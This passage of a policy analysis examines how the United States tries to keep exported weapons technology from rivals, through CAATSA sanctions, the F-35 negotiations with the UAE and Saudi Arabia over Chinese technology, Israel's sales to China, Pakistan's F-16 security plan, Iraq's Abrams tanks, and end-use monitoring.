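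Critics reply that each exemption encourages other buyers to wait out the threat of sanctions. If so, the effect was slow to appear. The first S-400s reached India in December 2021, the same month Indonesia's air force chief gave up on the Su-35. Egypt's jets were still in Russia the following spring, and the Philippines cancelled its order that summer. All three governments could see that India had avoided sanctions, but they seem to have concluded, sensibly, that they could not expect the same treatment.

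CAATSA's record looks worse if the aim was to cut Russia's income. The three abandoned contracts were worth about $3.4 billion together, less than India's alone. With Turkey's $2.5 billion order included, CAATSA stopped about 30 per cent of the value of these five deals, and that share would be lower after counting whatever Algeria paid for Egypt's jets. The law may also have stopped deals that are not publicly known. In early 2018 the State Department's spokeswoman, Heather Nauert, estimated that governments had already abandoned several billion dollars of Russian purchases, but her statement named none of them, and the department had reason to count generously because it was defending a new law.

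The fear of losing India may also have been exaggerated. In August 2025 Trump put an extra 25 per cent tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil. The tariff angered New Delhi, but the two governments still signed their new defence framework within three months. The relationship thus survived a harsher penalty than defenders of the exemption had said it could, though India might have reacted differently to arms sanctions that cut off aircraft parts.

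Exempting India was probably right in 2018, but Washington did it poorly. A formal waiver would have required the president to certify why this purchase was tolerable, and other buyers could have compared their own cases with those reasons. Instead, the United States took no action and left its reasons unstated. Schriver's warning about future purchases came closest to setting a limit, and India is now negotiating for five more squadrons, this time without a 2016 agreement to cite.

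## F-35 sales to the UAE and Saudi Arabia and the demand to limit Chinese technology

CAATSA does not penalise a country for buying Chinese equipment, so American officials who want a buyer to give it up have to make that a term of the sale. Their most ambitious attempt, and the main test of such a condition, was with the United Arab Emirates. The UAE wanted the F-35 but had already hired the Chinese company Huawei to build its 5G mobile network, and Washington asked it to remove the Huawei equipment. The UAE did not get the jet. Almost five years later, the State Department approved the sale of the F-35 to Saudi Arabia, which owns Chinese ballistic missiles, and announced no condition about China.

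### The 2020 package

Emirati officials asked for classified briefings on the F-35 as early as 2011, according to The Washington Institute's *Unpacking the UAE F-35 Negotiations*. The US offered them the jets only after the UAE recognised Israel in 2020 under the Abraham Accords. The Pentagon's 9 November 2020 notice to Congress, printed in the Congressional Record's *Arms Sales Notification* (2020), covered up to 50 jets for $10.4 billion. Up to 18 armed drones and about $10 billion of munitions brought the package to roughly $23 billion.

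The notice contains no term about China. In it, officials certified that the UAE could protect the technology to substantially the same degree as the US government, and warned that an advanced adversary who learned the jet's details could develop countermeasures. Senators who tried to block the sale narrowly lost the votes on the F-35, 49 to 47, and the drones, 50 to 46. Officials then reportedly signed letters of offer and acceptance on the morning of Joe Biden's inauguration (Abramson 2021, *U.S. Still Seeks Major UAE Arms Sale*).

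Those letters did not settle the question of the UAE's ties to China. According to Bloomberg's *Biden Prods UAE to Dump Huawei, Sowing Doubts on Key F-35*, Trump's officials at first persuaded the Emiratis to replace Huawei and pre-empt any Chinese plans for bases in the region, but the Emiratis then insisted on more ambiguous wording in the final deal. Biden inherited the signed agreement, and the two governments interpreted its terms on China differently.

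### How a phone network could expose a stealth jet

According to Grant Rumley, a former Pentagon adviser, in his Washington Institute analysis, American officials repeatedly warned that phone networks could be used to track the F-35 passively. Phone masts emit radio signals, and an aircraft flying through them reflects a little of each one. Whoever controls a dense network of masts near an air base could in principle use those reflections to follow a jet without switching on a radar, and the host country might never notice. The F-35 does not need the local phone network for its own communications, which Bloomberg reported were thought relatively safe from Chinese eavesdropping.

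Huawei's commercial network might also let China spy on pilots, mechanics and contractors through their phones. Andreas Krieg of King's College London considered the flight data stored on the ground a greater concern. He told Defense News, in an article published by C4ISRNET, that crews would download a second-by-second record of each flight, perhaps onto servers that Chinese companies had supplied or could access.

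Huawei equipment in the UAE's phone network is a less direct threat than the S-400, whose radar is designed to find aircraft like the F-35. It is also much harder to remove, because a government can put a missile battery in storage but has to keep its phone network running. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies suggested a narrower solution, in which the UAE would keep Huawei out of anything connected with its armed forces. She called this expensive but doable if someone monitored every contractor. It would have been a protective condition and far less of a burden than rebuilding a national network. But Harding also doubted that anyone could keep military and civilian systems fully apart, which is presumably why Washington asked for more.

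Other F-35 partners had faced similar pressure. Britain banned Huawei from its 5G networks, largely under American pressure, and most of the others restricted the company or chose a different supplier. South Korea did neither, yet it flies the F-35. Rumley attributes this to South Korea's economic ties with China. After South Korea accepted an American air-defence system in 2017, China boycotted its tourism, which cost it an estimated $5.1 billion. South Korea is a treaty ally that hosts a large American force, so Washington had other reasons to trust it. Even so, an Emirati negotiator could fairly have pointed out that Huawei's presence had not disqualified every buyer.

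### The deadline for Huawei

The Biden administration reviewed the sale and announced in April 2021 that it would go ahead. A State Department spokesperson told Abramson that officials were still working out the UAE's obligations "before, during, and after delivery". Bloomberg soon reported that one US demand was for the UAE to remove Huawei from its networks within four years, before the first jets were due in 2026 or 2027. Emirati officials replied that they would need more time and an equally affordable alternative.

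The argument over timing mattered because an extension of even two or three years would have moved the deadline past the first deliveries. Washington would then have had only later aircraft, parts and software to withhold.

Price was also a problem, and American officials had little to offer because the possible replacements came from Samsung, Ericsson and Nokia, none of them American. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who ran the Abu Dhabi wealth fund Mubadala and served as presidential envoy to China, said publicly that any replacement had to be competitive in price and technology. China was the UAE's largest trading partner in 2020, with $53.67 billion of trade, more than double the American figure. Under the removal condition, the UAE would have had to offend its main trading partner, pay for a second network and accept worse value in return for permission to buy $10.4 billion of aircraft.

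### Khalifa port

In early 2021 Chinese military aircraft delivered crates of unknown material to the UAE. Later that year American intelligence agencies judged that China might be building a secret military installation at Khalifa port, north of Abu Dhabi. A base there would have put Chinese personnel close to al-Dhafra, the air base that hosts thousands of American troops.

The UAE gave way on this demand, at least at first. Anwar Gargash, a senior Emirati diplomat, told a Washington audience in December 2021, "We took these American concerns into consideration and we stopped the work." He added that the UAE's position had not changed and that the facilities "were not really military facilities". With this denial, the UAE could yield without admitting that it had let China build a base.

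The pause may not have lasted. In April 2023 the Washington Post reported, citing leaked US intelligence documents, that construction at the site had resumed. If so, the UAE had met the demand for about a year, during which Washington neither withheld nor offered anything new. A government can fairly easily agree to stop work on a half-built facility because it can start again whenever the pressure eases.

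### The suspension of December 2021

On 3 December 2021 the UAE agreed to buy 80 Rafale fighters from France for €14 billion (about $15.8 billion). Within two weeks it told Washington it would suspend talks on the F-35. According to Reuters' *UAE suspending talks on F-35 jets amid US concerns over China ties*, an Emirati official cited "technical requirements, sovereign operational restrictions, and cost/benefit analysis". The official added that the United States remained the UAE's preferred provider of advanced defence equipment and that the talks might reopen.

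The wording mentions neither China nor Huawei. "Technical requirements" probably refers to the safeguards against Chinese espionage, and The Soufan Center (2021) wrote that Emirati officials had reportedly cited American insistence on limits to Huawei. "Sovereign operational restrictions" most likely means limits on how the UAE could use the jets. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in TWZ's *UAE F-35 stealth fighter deal hangs by a thread*, Washington probably wanted a guarantee that the UAE would not use the F-35 in Libya or Yemen, where it had intervened, in addition to the standard rule that buyers use American weapons only for purposes such as self-defence.

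John Kirby, then the Pentagon's spokesman, said that American requirements on use were universal, non-negotiable and not specific to the UAE, according to Dawn's *UAE suspends talks with US on purchase of F-35 planes, drones*. The UAE could still see a general rule about self-defence as aimed at it, because it had recently intervened in two foreign civil wars.

It is unclear which demand ended the talks. Air University's *Three Broken Teacups*, an American military study of the relationship, lists restrictions on the use of American systems, pressure over China and slow deliveries of missile defences together. The UAE claimed by early 2021 that it no longer took an active part in the Yemen war, so a promise about Yemen would have required less of it than replacing its phone network. This suggests the Chinese terms mattered more, but the Emirati statement does not rank its reasons.

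American officials thought that the UAE was bargaining, partly because a relatively junior official had written the letter. The UAE had used a similar tactic before. In the late 1990s it bought 30 French Mirage fighters and warned that it would look elsewhere for more unless Washington improved the F-16s on offer. It got an F-16 more advanced than those the US Air Force was flying. Rumley calls the Rafale purchase a repeat of this tactic. It did not work this time because relaxing the safeguards would have put the secrets of the United States' own F-35s at risk, whereas adding a better radar to an F-16 had lost it little.

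### What the UAE did next

The UAE kept working with Huawei and the Chinese armed forces. Its air force held its first joint exercise with China's in Xinjiang in August 2023, and another the following summer. *Emirati F-35 prospects languish amid high-stakes Chinese, US courting* (Gosselin-Malo, 2024) reported that in April 2024 the UAE sent defence officials to both Beijing and Washington for talks within weeks.

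That September, Cornwell (2024), in *UAE to ask Trump to fulfil F-35 deal if he's re-elected*, cited several people who expected the UAE to revive its F-35 request if Trump won. A day later, a senior Emirati official denied this, saying that the reasons given in 2021 "underpin our ongoing position", whoever won the election (The Jerusalem Post, *UAE does not plan to re-open F-35 fighter jet talks with US*). The official may have wanted to avoid taking sides in an American campaign, but the denial was also consistent with the UAE's earlier refusal.

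Less than two weeks after that, Biden named the UAE a Major Defense Partner, a status that only India had held until then. It came with promises of closer training and military cooperation. The UAE still had Huawei equipment in its networks and had held two exercises with the Chinese air force, so the administration had evidently decided to refuse the F-35 without letting the refusal damage the rest of the relationship.

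The UAE still had no F-35s in 2026. *The UAE and the F-35*, from the UAE Embassy in Washington, describes the programme's timeline as "under discussion" and gives no date. The Emirati fighter project that made visible progress that year was with France. In October the two countries signed a common strategy for developing the F5, the next version of the Rafale, according to Aviation Week's *France, UAE Sign Common Strategy On Rafale F5 Development* (2026).

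### Saudi Arabia's missiles and Trump's promise

Saudi Arabia is the largest customer for American arms, and its military ties with China are older than the UAE's. China has sold it ballistic missiles for decades and has reportedly helped it make its own. The two navies exercised together in 2023 and again in October 2025. Huawei opened a cloud facility in Riyadh in 2023 that supports government services, and the state-owned China Telecom started a project in 2024 to supply Saudi government institutions with 5G and AI services.

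On 17 November 2025, the day before Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited the White House, Trump announced that he would sell Saudi Arabia F-35s. The New York Times had reported a few days earlier that Pentagon officials feared Chinese espionage would compromise the jet. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025), three members of Congress cited a reported warning to the same effect from the Defense Intelligence Agency. They reminded the administration that Trump had removed Turkey from the programme over a Russian system, even though Turkey, unlike Saudi Arabia, belongs to NATO. They also asked whether the administration had made the sale conditional on Saudi Arabia ending its military and digital cooperation with China.

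Outside critics wanted Saudi Arabia to limit its military ties with China if it was to get the F-35. Bradley Bowman of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, told Axios' *Allies and analysts sweat Saudi F-35s* (2025) that a country wanting the jet "can't be doing military exercises with China" and probably should not be working with it on ballistic missiles. An article in Real Clear Defense (2025) argued that Riyadh should not face a lower standard than Abu Dhabi. Some people answer that China has already stolen data on the F-35. A Pentagon advisory board reported in 2013 that Chinese hackers had reached the programme. Bowman replied, in Michigan Public's *What to know about the F-35 fighter jet*, that constant upgrades have made the stolen data less valuable, and that the Saudis would hardly want a jet they believed was compromised.

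Supporters of the sale see it as a way to compete with China. Can Kasapoğlu of the Hudson Institute argues in *Saudi F-35 Gambit* that it can keep Riyadh from drifting towards Beijing. An F-35 fleet would tie the Saudi air force to the United States for decades, because foreign owners update the jet's electronic-warfare data at a centre on American soil. But Saudi Arabia already flies large numbers of American F-15s, and that dependence has not kept it from buying Chinese missiles. The Aviationist expected in *Trump Says F-35 Sale to Saudi Arabia Has Been Approved* (2026) that the sale would not harm Riyadh's ties with Beijing.

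Saudi Arabia's defence minister lobbied for the jets in Washington in July 2026. On 17 September the State Department approved the sale of 48 for an estimated $24.3 billion. Reuters' *US clears way for $24.3 billion fighter jet sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026) described the terms in some detail but mentioned no condition about China.

Journalists disagreed about whether this approval started Congress's 30-day review. According to Al-Monitor's *Trump administration approves $24B sale of F-35 jets to Saudi Arabia* (2026), formal notification and the review were still to come. D'Urso (2026), in *U.S. Approves F-35 Foreign Military Sale to Saudi Arabia*, treated the State Department's release as the notification. The Emirati case favours D'Urso's reading, because the Pentagon wrote to Congress first and planned its press release for afterwards. If officials kept to that order, the 30 days ran out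 in mid-October. Zengerle (2026), in *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, reported that senators expected to vote on a Saudi measure in early December, but it concerned a civilian nuclear agreement, not the F-35s. Whether or not the review has ended, Congress can pass a law to block or condition an arms sale at any time until delivery, which for the Saudi jets is probably years away.

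### Public terms and reported ones

Most of what is known about the US conditions on Chinese technology comes from anonymous officials. American officials declined to confirm publicly that they had asked the UAE to remove Huawei.

| Subject | On the public record | Reported only |
|---|---|---|
| UAE: guarding the jet | Officials certified to Congress in 2020 that it could | Extra safeguards against Chinese espionage, whose contents nobody has published |
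| UAE: Huawei | No published term | Remove it within four years, before the first delivery |
| UAE: Chinese military sites | Gargash's statement that the UAE stopped work at the port | An earlier understanding that the UAE would pre-empt any Chinese base |
| UAE: use of the jets | The general limits in American law | A guarantee against use in Libya or Yemen |
| Saudi Arabia: ties with China | No published term; lawmakers asked whether there was one | Warnings from Pentagon officials, but no specific demand |
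| Saudi Arabia: relations with Israel | Trump attached this to the nuclear agreement | Israel asked him to attach it to the jets |

Saudi Arabia may have privately promised to limit Chinese technology. US officials might keep such a promise quiet to spare Riyadh a quarrel with Beijing, and they could still write terms into the final contract. But Congress cannot check a promise it cannot see, and the Emirati deal, which was vaguely worded, broke down within a year.

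### China, Israel and price

Since 2008, US law has protected Israel's "qualitative military edge", meaning that Israel must keep better weapons than its neighbours. This affects any Gulf arms purchase, and its effects can easily be mistaken for those of US concerns about Chinese technology.

In the Emirati case, concerns about Israel's military advantage are fairly easy to separate from concerns about Chinese technology. The UAE had recognised Israel, whose government accepted American assurances that it would keep its advantage. Some senators still objected on Israel's behalf, but they failed to block the sale. When the talks failed a year later, the open disputes were about Chinese technology and how the UAE could use the jets.

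Saudi Arabia has not recognised Israel. Axios' *U.S. will sell Saudi Arabia advanced F-35 fighter jets, Trump says* (2025) reports an Israeli official saying that Israel did not oppose the sale but wanted it to depend on Saudi recognition. Trump did not set that condition for the jets, but he did for the nuclear agreement in July 2026, which he called "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords. The Saudi jets will reportedly be less advanced than Israel's, much as Saudi Arabia received F-15s with downgraded radars in the 1990s.

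Officials can protect Israel's military edge by selling a downgraded F-35, because Israel only needs something better than the buyer has. A downgrade does much less to keep the technology from China. Simpler electronics would give a spy less to steal, but as far as anyone outside the programme knows, a Saudi F-35 would have the same stealthy shape as an American one.

Price probably mattered least. In the Emirati notice, the F-35s came to about $208 million each, including support, compared with about $198 million for each Rafale. The packages differ, so the comparison is rough, but it does not suggest that the UAE couldn't afford the F-35. The phrase "cost/benefit analysis" makes more sense if the UAE counted the cost of replacing Huawei as part of the price of the jets. Saudi Arabia was willing to consider $24.3 billion for 48 aircraft, or about $506 million each. Germany's package was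 $8.4 billion for 35, less than half as much per jet.

Saudi Arabia did better than the UAE in seeking the F-35 because the US president changed, not because of how the two buyers behaved. Saudi Arabia has Chinese missiles as well as Chinese networks, and it had not recognised Israel, so on conduct alone it should have done no better than the UAE. Trump accepted vague wording on Chinese technology from the UAE in 2021, Biden tried to make it precise, and Trump then approved the Saudi jets without any public condition on Chinese technology. The 2026 war with Iran, which drew in Saudi Arabia, and Saudi pledges to invest almost $1 trillion in the United States also made refusal harder.

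Congress could have made the condition outlast an administration by writing it into law. In April 2021 two Democratic senators, Bob Menendez and Dianne Feinstein, reintroduced a bill that would have required formal certifications before any Middle Eastern country other than Israel received the F-35, but it never became law. Turkey's case shows how much difference a law makes, since the legal ban on its F-35s bound Trump even when he wanted to sell.

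### What the refusal cost the UAE

The UAE did not remove Huawei equipment, so the removal condition counts as refused. The United States enforced it by not delivering the jets. No F-35 secrets reached China through Abu Dhabi, but the United States lost a $10.4 billion F-35 sale, along with the sale of drones and munitions.

The UAE's direct loss is a stealth fighter, and that loss is only now beginning to matter. The first F-35s were due in 2026 or 2027, so even if the UAE had accepted every US term, it would have had few or none when Iran began striking the Gulf states in 2026. The Rafale is capable but not stealthy, and only the United States could have supplied the F-35. The UAE also has well-kept F-16s and Mirages, so it was under less pressure to buy quickly.

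Refusal seems to have done the UAE little harm otherwise. It became a Major Defense Partner, and in March 2026 Washington used emergency powers to speed more weapons to it. Washington has since approved AI chips for both Gulf states, despite allegations that the Emirati company G42 helped Huawei. France also gained. It sent air defences to the UAE during the war, and Abu Dhabi now regards it as an especially reliable supplier, according to Hindustan Times' *France, UAE revive Rafale warplane development amid French budget woes* (2026). The UAE is already the largest foreign buyer of the Rafale, and helping to develop the next version should give it more say over its future aircraft than any F-35 customer of its size could expect.

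The UAE's refusal could do it more harm if Saudi Arabia becomes the first Arab state to fly the F-35. The UAE recognised Israel six years ago partly because it expected to get the aircraft, and it would have to watch a neighbour that has not recognised Israel receive it. But a Saudi delivery on the published terms would also strengthen the UAE's bargaining position, because American officials would struggle to explain why the UAE must replace its phone network first.

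## Keeping delivered weapons out of a rival's hands: Israel and Pakistan

The UAE lost the F-35 partly because it would not take Chinese equipment out of its phone network. Pakistan builds a fighter jointly with China and buys most of its weapons there, yet it has flown American F-16s since the 1980s, and Washington is now helping to keep them flying until 2040. American officials asked Pakistan to guard the aircraft and sent staff to check, but did not ask it to break with China. Similarly, they required Israel to keep certain weapons technology away from China but let it go on trading with China in other things.

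These conditions were easier to agree on than a change of alignment would have been, but the United States still needed leverage to enforce them, and a partner can break them without anyone noticing.

### The Phalcon radar aircraft

The Phalcon is an Israeli radar that, mounted on a large aircraft, lets the crew track distant planes and direct fighters towards them. Israel and China began discussing a sale in 1994 or 1995. Israel kept Washington informed, and the Clinton administration did not fully approve but raised no objection, according to the Middle East Institute New Delhi. By 2000 China had signed for one system and wanted four, worth around $1 billion. American officials had by then come to see the sale as a danger in any war over Taiwan.

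The usual non-transfer condition did not apply, because it covers American equipment and the Phalcon was Israeli. Israel had to tell Washington about a foreign sale only if the product contained American systems, FlightGlobal reported. So American politicians and officials threatened other things that Israel wanted. In April 2000 the Senate majority leader, Trent Lott, and four other senior senators wrote to Prime Minister Ehud Barak, implying that the sale could put a multi-billion-dollar aid package at risk. Representative Sonny Callahan proposed withholding $250 million in aid, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel Halts Chinese Phalcon Deal*. Israeli companies also found that American approvals for joint research and for exports with American parts had slowed. "The sanctions are not official but suddenly everything is by the book," an industry source told FlightGlobal. Washington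 denied that there were any sanctions.

Barak cancelled the sale that July. A year later his successor and political rival, Ariel Sharon, wrote to China's president that Israel would not reconsider, as the Arms Control Association's *Israel Cancels Radar Deal With China* (2001) reported. Israel then paid China $350 million in compensation, according to FlightGlobal, which is more than the price of one aircraft, based on the reported price for four. Few American demands on a partner have held as clearly as this one, since Israel gave up a signed contract to meet it and kept to the decision under a new government.

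During the dispute Washington also asked for advance notice of every Israeli defence export, including those without American parts. An Israeli industry source called this a possible "death blow" and pointed out that Israeli and American companies often compete for the same customers. A supplier that can veto a partner's exports on security grounds can also use the veto to help its own firms, and the partner has no good way to tell why a sale was blocked.

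### The Harpy drones

In January 2003 Israel assured Washington that it would not export any item that could harm American security, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israeli Arms Exports to China of Growing Concern to U.S* (2003). The assurance left open who would judge the harm and whether it covered servicing weapons Israel had already sold, and both gaps mattered within two years.

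The Harpy is an Israeli drone that patrols an area by itself and dives into any hostile radar that switches on. Israel sold it to China in the 1990s. In 2002 the Washington Times reported that several had appeared in a Chinese military exercise opposite Taiwan, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The U.S. Factor in Israel's Military Relations with China*. Two years later a commission that advises Congress on China singled out the Harpy as a threat to command posts on Taiwan and to American forces in the region.

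The dispute began in December 2004 over work Israel had agreed to do on the drones. Israeli officials said they were refurbishing old equipment that Israel had exported with American consent. FlightGlobal, citing the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, reported that American officials believed Israel was upgrading the drones with technology the United States had shared, and that Israeli officials had lied to them. The Arms Control Association described the work as a sale of spare parts for as many as 100 drones. Outsiders cannot tell who was right, because a replacement part may perform better than the original.

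Washington imposed harsher penalties than it had over the Phalcon. It reportedly suspended several joint projects, and the Pentagon threatened to exclude Israel from the F-35 programme. Israeli media wrote of a "boycott" of the senior defence officials who dealt with China, according to the Middle East Forum's *At What Cost Israel-China Ties*. No statute required these penalties, so officials could lift them as soon as they were satisfied. Turkey's exclusion from the F-35, by contrast, has been written into law since 2019.

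In August 2005 the two defence ministries announced that they had signed an understanding on technology exports, but they did not publish its terms. Israel then changed how it controls its arms trade. Its defence ministry had until then strongly influenced technological relations with China, according to *Between Beijing and Washington*, an article on Israel's technology transfers. A ministry that wants its arms industry to prosper is a poor judge of which sales to forbid. In 2006 the ministry set up a separate Defense Export Controls Agency, and a 2007 law made licences compulsory and gave the foreign ministry a say. Israel has not openly resumed arms sales to China since.

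This is probably the most durable arrangement in the American record, apparently because Israel took over enforcement. American officials no longer have to discover each sale and threaten to withhold aid to stop it, because Israeli officials are legally required to refuse it first. Few partners would go so far, though. Israel received billions of dollars in American military aid and had no other supplier that could replace the United States. Kumaraswamy's *Israel-China Relations and the Phalcon Controversy* describes Israel as having sought a middle path between a strategic ally and a "strategic customer", which is a much weaker form of hedging than Turkey's or the UAE's.

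Later disputes concerned Chinese investment, which arms-export laws do not cover. In 2015 a Shanghai company won the right to run a new container terminal at Haifa, a port that American warships visit. After American complaints, Israel created a committee in 2019 to review foreign investments, but the Chinese-run terminal still opened in 2021. Under American pressure, Israel had stopped selling weapons to China but was slower to turn away Chinese investment.

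### The security plan for Pakistan's F-16s

In June 2006 the Bush administration notified Congress of a sale to Pakistan worth up to $5.1 billion, including as many as 36 F-16s, according to *Pakistan-U.S. Relations*. Members of both parties feared that China would get a close look at the aircraft. Pakistan was developing a fighter with China, and the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan had sold Pakistan's most secret technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

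John Hillen, an assistant secretary of state, answered them on 20 July. His testimony, in the House Committee on International Relations' *Proposed Sale of F-16 Aircraft and Weapons Systems to Pakistan* (2006), set out a plan that he said greatly exceeded the US Air Force's rules for guarding its own F-16s:

- American officials survey the bases, and Pakistan receives no aircraft or munitions until it fully complies with the plan.
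- American staff stay in Pakistan to monitor compliance.
- They take an inventory of all F-16 aircraft, equipment, munitions and technical data twice a year, and of some other systems more often.
- The F-16s stay in separate, restricted areas, and Pakistan may not mix them with aircraft from third countries.
- Only Pakistani air force personnel whom officials have approved in advance may have routine access, under a two-person rule.
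- Those personnel may remove and replace components, but contractors and foreign nationals may do no maintenance at all.
- Pakistan needs American approval before it flies the F-16s abroad or uses them in exercises with third nations.

Tom Lantos, the committee's senior Democrat, supported the sale but called the plan inadequate. Another Democrat, Brad Sherman, objected that however well Pakistan guarded the bases, hundreds of its engineers and pilots would learn the aircraft in detail, and any of them could take drawings and photographs to Chinese agents. He wanted Congress to go through the electronics item by item and leave out anything too sensitive to risk losing. In response to a similar worry, Hillen said the administration had already removed some technologies that normally come with an F-16.

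Hillen also argued that refusing the sale would help China most, because Chinese officers would get the access to Pakistan's military that Americans could have had. The committee's Republican chairman, Henry Hyde, called this "a cheery interpretation".

### What the plan cost

Two leaked cables from the US embassy in Islamabad show that the terms were hard to meet. American inspectors rejected Mushaf, the existing F-16 base, because French and Russian-designed aircraft also flew from it. They accepted Shahbaz, a base further south, but found none of the required physical security there. U.S. Embassy Islamabad's *The Way Forward for Pakistan's F-16 Program* (2009) put the cost of building and defending a separate base at about $25 million.

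By that October Pakistan estimated that the base improvements would cost $210 million, according to a cable that The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, described. The plan also called for 45 Americans, 40 of them at Shahbaz, to provide a round-the-clock presence for five years at $30 million a year. Together, the base work and the American staff would have cost $360 million, about a quarter of the $1.43 billion Pakistan was paying for 18 new jets. Pakistan was already behind on its payments for the aircraft.

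The embassy doubted that all of these restrictions were useful. Strictly applied, the ban on mixing aircraft would have kept Pakistan's rescue helicopters off the base because a French company had made them. In U.S. Embassy Islamabad's *F-16 Basing* (2007), the ambassador, Anne Patterson, wrote that the basing restrictions "simply do not improve the security of U.S. technology". She suggested letting Pakistan's other aircraft use a different part of the same airfield. Embassies tend to favour their hosts, and hers was trying to avoid a row, but her objection was reasonable, since a Pakistani crew in a French helicopter was unlikely to pass U.S. technology to China.

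US officials were not always sure what conditions they had set. In 2006 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice told Congress that Pakistan's older F-16s would have to go abroad for their upgrades, and the work went to a Turkish company. The ambassador informed Pakistan's air chief in July 2007. By 2009 US officials were still debating whether the ban on Pakistani technicians helping with the upgrades came from the contract or from a conversation with congressional staff, so Pakistan could hardly be blamed if it missed the condition.

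### Whether Pakistan complied

In January 2009 the embassy did not believe that Shahbaz would be ready for deliveries the next year. In October 2010 three more new F-16s arrived there, according to CENTCOM's *Pakistan Air Force receives three new F-16s from U.S* (2010). No public source shows whether Pakistan had worked faster than the embassy expected or Washington had accepted less than full compliance. The standard did change in at least one respect, because F-16s and an American monitoring team were later at Mushaf too, according to CLAWS, an Indian military think tank.

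The best evidence of a breach is a letter that Andrea Thompson, a US under secretary of state, sent to the head of Pakistan's air force in August 2019. India and Pakistan had fought an air battle over Kashmir six months earlier. Thompson wrote that Pakistan had moved F-16s to bases that Washington had not approved, which violated the terms of sale and could expose American technology to third parties. According to *US rebuked Pak for F-16 misuse* (Jha, 2019), she added that Pakistan had not let American officials assess the security of its bases for four years. This was a serious failure because the plan depended on inspections by American staff, and the security assessment was one of the most important checks.

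Washington kept supporting Pakistan's F-16s. A few weeks before the letter, it had approved $125 million to keep monitoring staff in place, as DW's *US approves support for Pakistan's F-16s* (2019) reported. In February 2025 it released another $397 million for the monitoring programme. A congressional aide said the programme was meant to ensure that Pakistan used the jets against terrorists and not against India, according to Dawn's *US releases $397m for monitoring programme of Pakistan's F-16s*. That aim is much more ambitious than keeping the aircraft away from China, and it had already failed in the 2019 fighting.

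In December 2025 the Pentagon proposed a $686 million upgrade to extend the fleet's life to 2040. The notice, Congressional Record's *Transmittal No. 22–08* (2025), certified that Pakistan could protect the technology to substantially the same degree as the US government. Officials had certified the same about the UAE in 2020, before the F-35 talks broke down over safeguards against Chinese espionage. The certification seems closer to standard wording than to a finding, so it deserves little weight, and India evidently gives it little. In October 2026 its defence minister spoke to his American counterpart about the upgrade and the sharing of technology with a third country, according to Hindustan Times' *Defence minister Rajnath Singh flags concern over US military aid to Pakistan* (2026).

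Still, there is no public evidence that China obtained secrets from the F-16s covered by the plan. CLAWS has a strong reason to publicise such a leak. Its account of 2019 accuses Pakistan of giving China an American cruise missile that crashed in Pakistan in 1998, but mentions no leak from these aircraft. So Pakistan may well have met the core of the condition, although it broke terms meant to protect the aircraft's secrets.

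### The helicopter at Abbottabad

In May 2011, six months after that delivery to Shahbaz, American commandos killed Osama bin Laden in the Pakistani town of Abbottabad. They left behind part of a secret stealth helicopter that had crashed during the raid. According to CLAWS, Pakistan reportedly let Chinese specialists examine the wreck, but China's defence ministry denied it.

If the report is true, Pakistan showed Chinese technicians the wrecked helicopter, which was far more secret than the F-16s it was keeping them away from. Pakistan had signed nothing about the helicopter, no American was on the site to watch it, and there were no further helicopter deliveries to lose. The raid had also humiliated its army. The comparison suggests that the F-16 terms had some effect, since goodwill plainly was not protecting American technology that year. It is only suggestive, because Chinese engineers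 had more to learn from the wreck than from a fighter that first flew in the 1970s.

### Iraq's Abrams tanks

Starting in 2008, Iraq bought 140 American Abrams tanks for $2 billion, according to Defense Mirror's *General Dynamics Wins $92M To build 120mm Tank Ammunition for Iraq* (2019). During the war against the Islamic State, some passed to the Popular Mobilization Forces, a coalition of mostly Shiite militias, several of which Iran supports. An American inspector general's report, quoted in Kurdistan24's *US report confirms nine Abrams tanks ended up with Iranian-backed militias*, put the number at "as many as nine". DFRLab's *Iraq Reconsiders Its Military Equipment Suppliers* (2018) put it at nine or more and reported that the militias had used the tanks against Kurdish forces in northern Iraq.

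After one of those battles, near Kirkuk, a burned-out tank turned up at the Iraqi workshop of its manufacturer, General Dynamics, Rudaw reported, citing the magazine Foreign Policy. The loss came to light anyway because the tanks were too large to hide and needed the manufacturer's mechanics, but a smaller weapon might never have come back for repair.

Baghdad had a partial defence because the militias are legally part of Iraq's security forces, as a Pentagon spokesman acknowledged in AFP's *Pro-Iranian militia used US Abrams tanks in Syria* (2018). But an Iraqi news report, relayed in Defense Mirror's *US Suspends Abrams Tank Maintenance in Iraq*, said the contract authorised only the army to use the tanks. It also said General Dynamics stopped maintenance in December 2017, with 60 of the 140 tanks out of service.

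Reports differ on how much support Washington withdrew. StrategyPage's *Iraq Returning To The T-72* (2018) reported that the Americans had withdrawn technicians, stopped supplying parts and held up new tanks until Iraq found the last two missing ones. But a State Department official told the trade publication Shephard that the United States was still helping to maintain the fleet (*US continues Iraqi Abrams support, despite Iranian militia use*). Most likely the contractor's work paused while other help continued. Iraq recovered most or all of the tanks, and by May 2019 General Dynamics had a $92.4 million contract for more Iraqi tank ammunition.

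The pressure worked quickly because a tank fleet at war needs parts immediately. But Iran had already had a chance to examine the tanks, and returning them would not take back anything it had learned. DFRLab recorded the fear that Iran would use them to develop its own tanks. Iraq was also reconsidering its reliance on American armour, and StrategyPage reported that it was going back to the Russian-designed T-72.

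### What inspectors can count

End-use monitoring, the American checks on exported weapons, consists largely of counting. In 2019, after India said it had shot down a Pakistani F-16, Pakistan invited the Americans to count its F-16s. They found none missing, according to a Foreign Policy report that The Wire summarised. An inventory worked well in this case because the aircraft were few and large, and Pakistan wanted them counted.

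American auditors have found that even inventory checks often run late. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that staff had not checked serial numbers on time for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion in closely monitored weapons sent to Ukraine, but did not conclude that anyone had diverted the weapons. Misuse gets even less attention. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2022 that the State Department could not show that it had investigated any possible unauthorised use of American equipment by Saudi Arabia or the UAE in Yemen.

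| What might happen | Would an inventory reveal it? | What else might |
|---|---|---|
| A whole weapon disappears | Yes, at the next count | Its appearance on a battlefield or in a workshop |
| The partner moves it to an unapproved base | Only if the count falls at the right time | Staff who live on the base; satellite images |
| Foreign engineers measure or photograph it | No | An informant; a familiar feature in the rival's next design |
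| A trained technician describes it to a rival | No | Very little |
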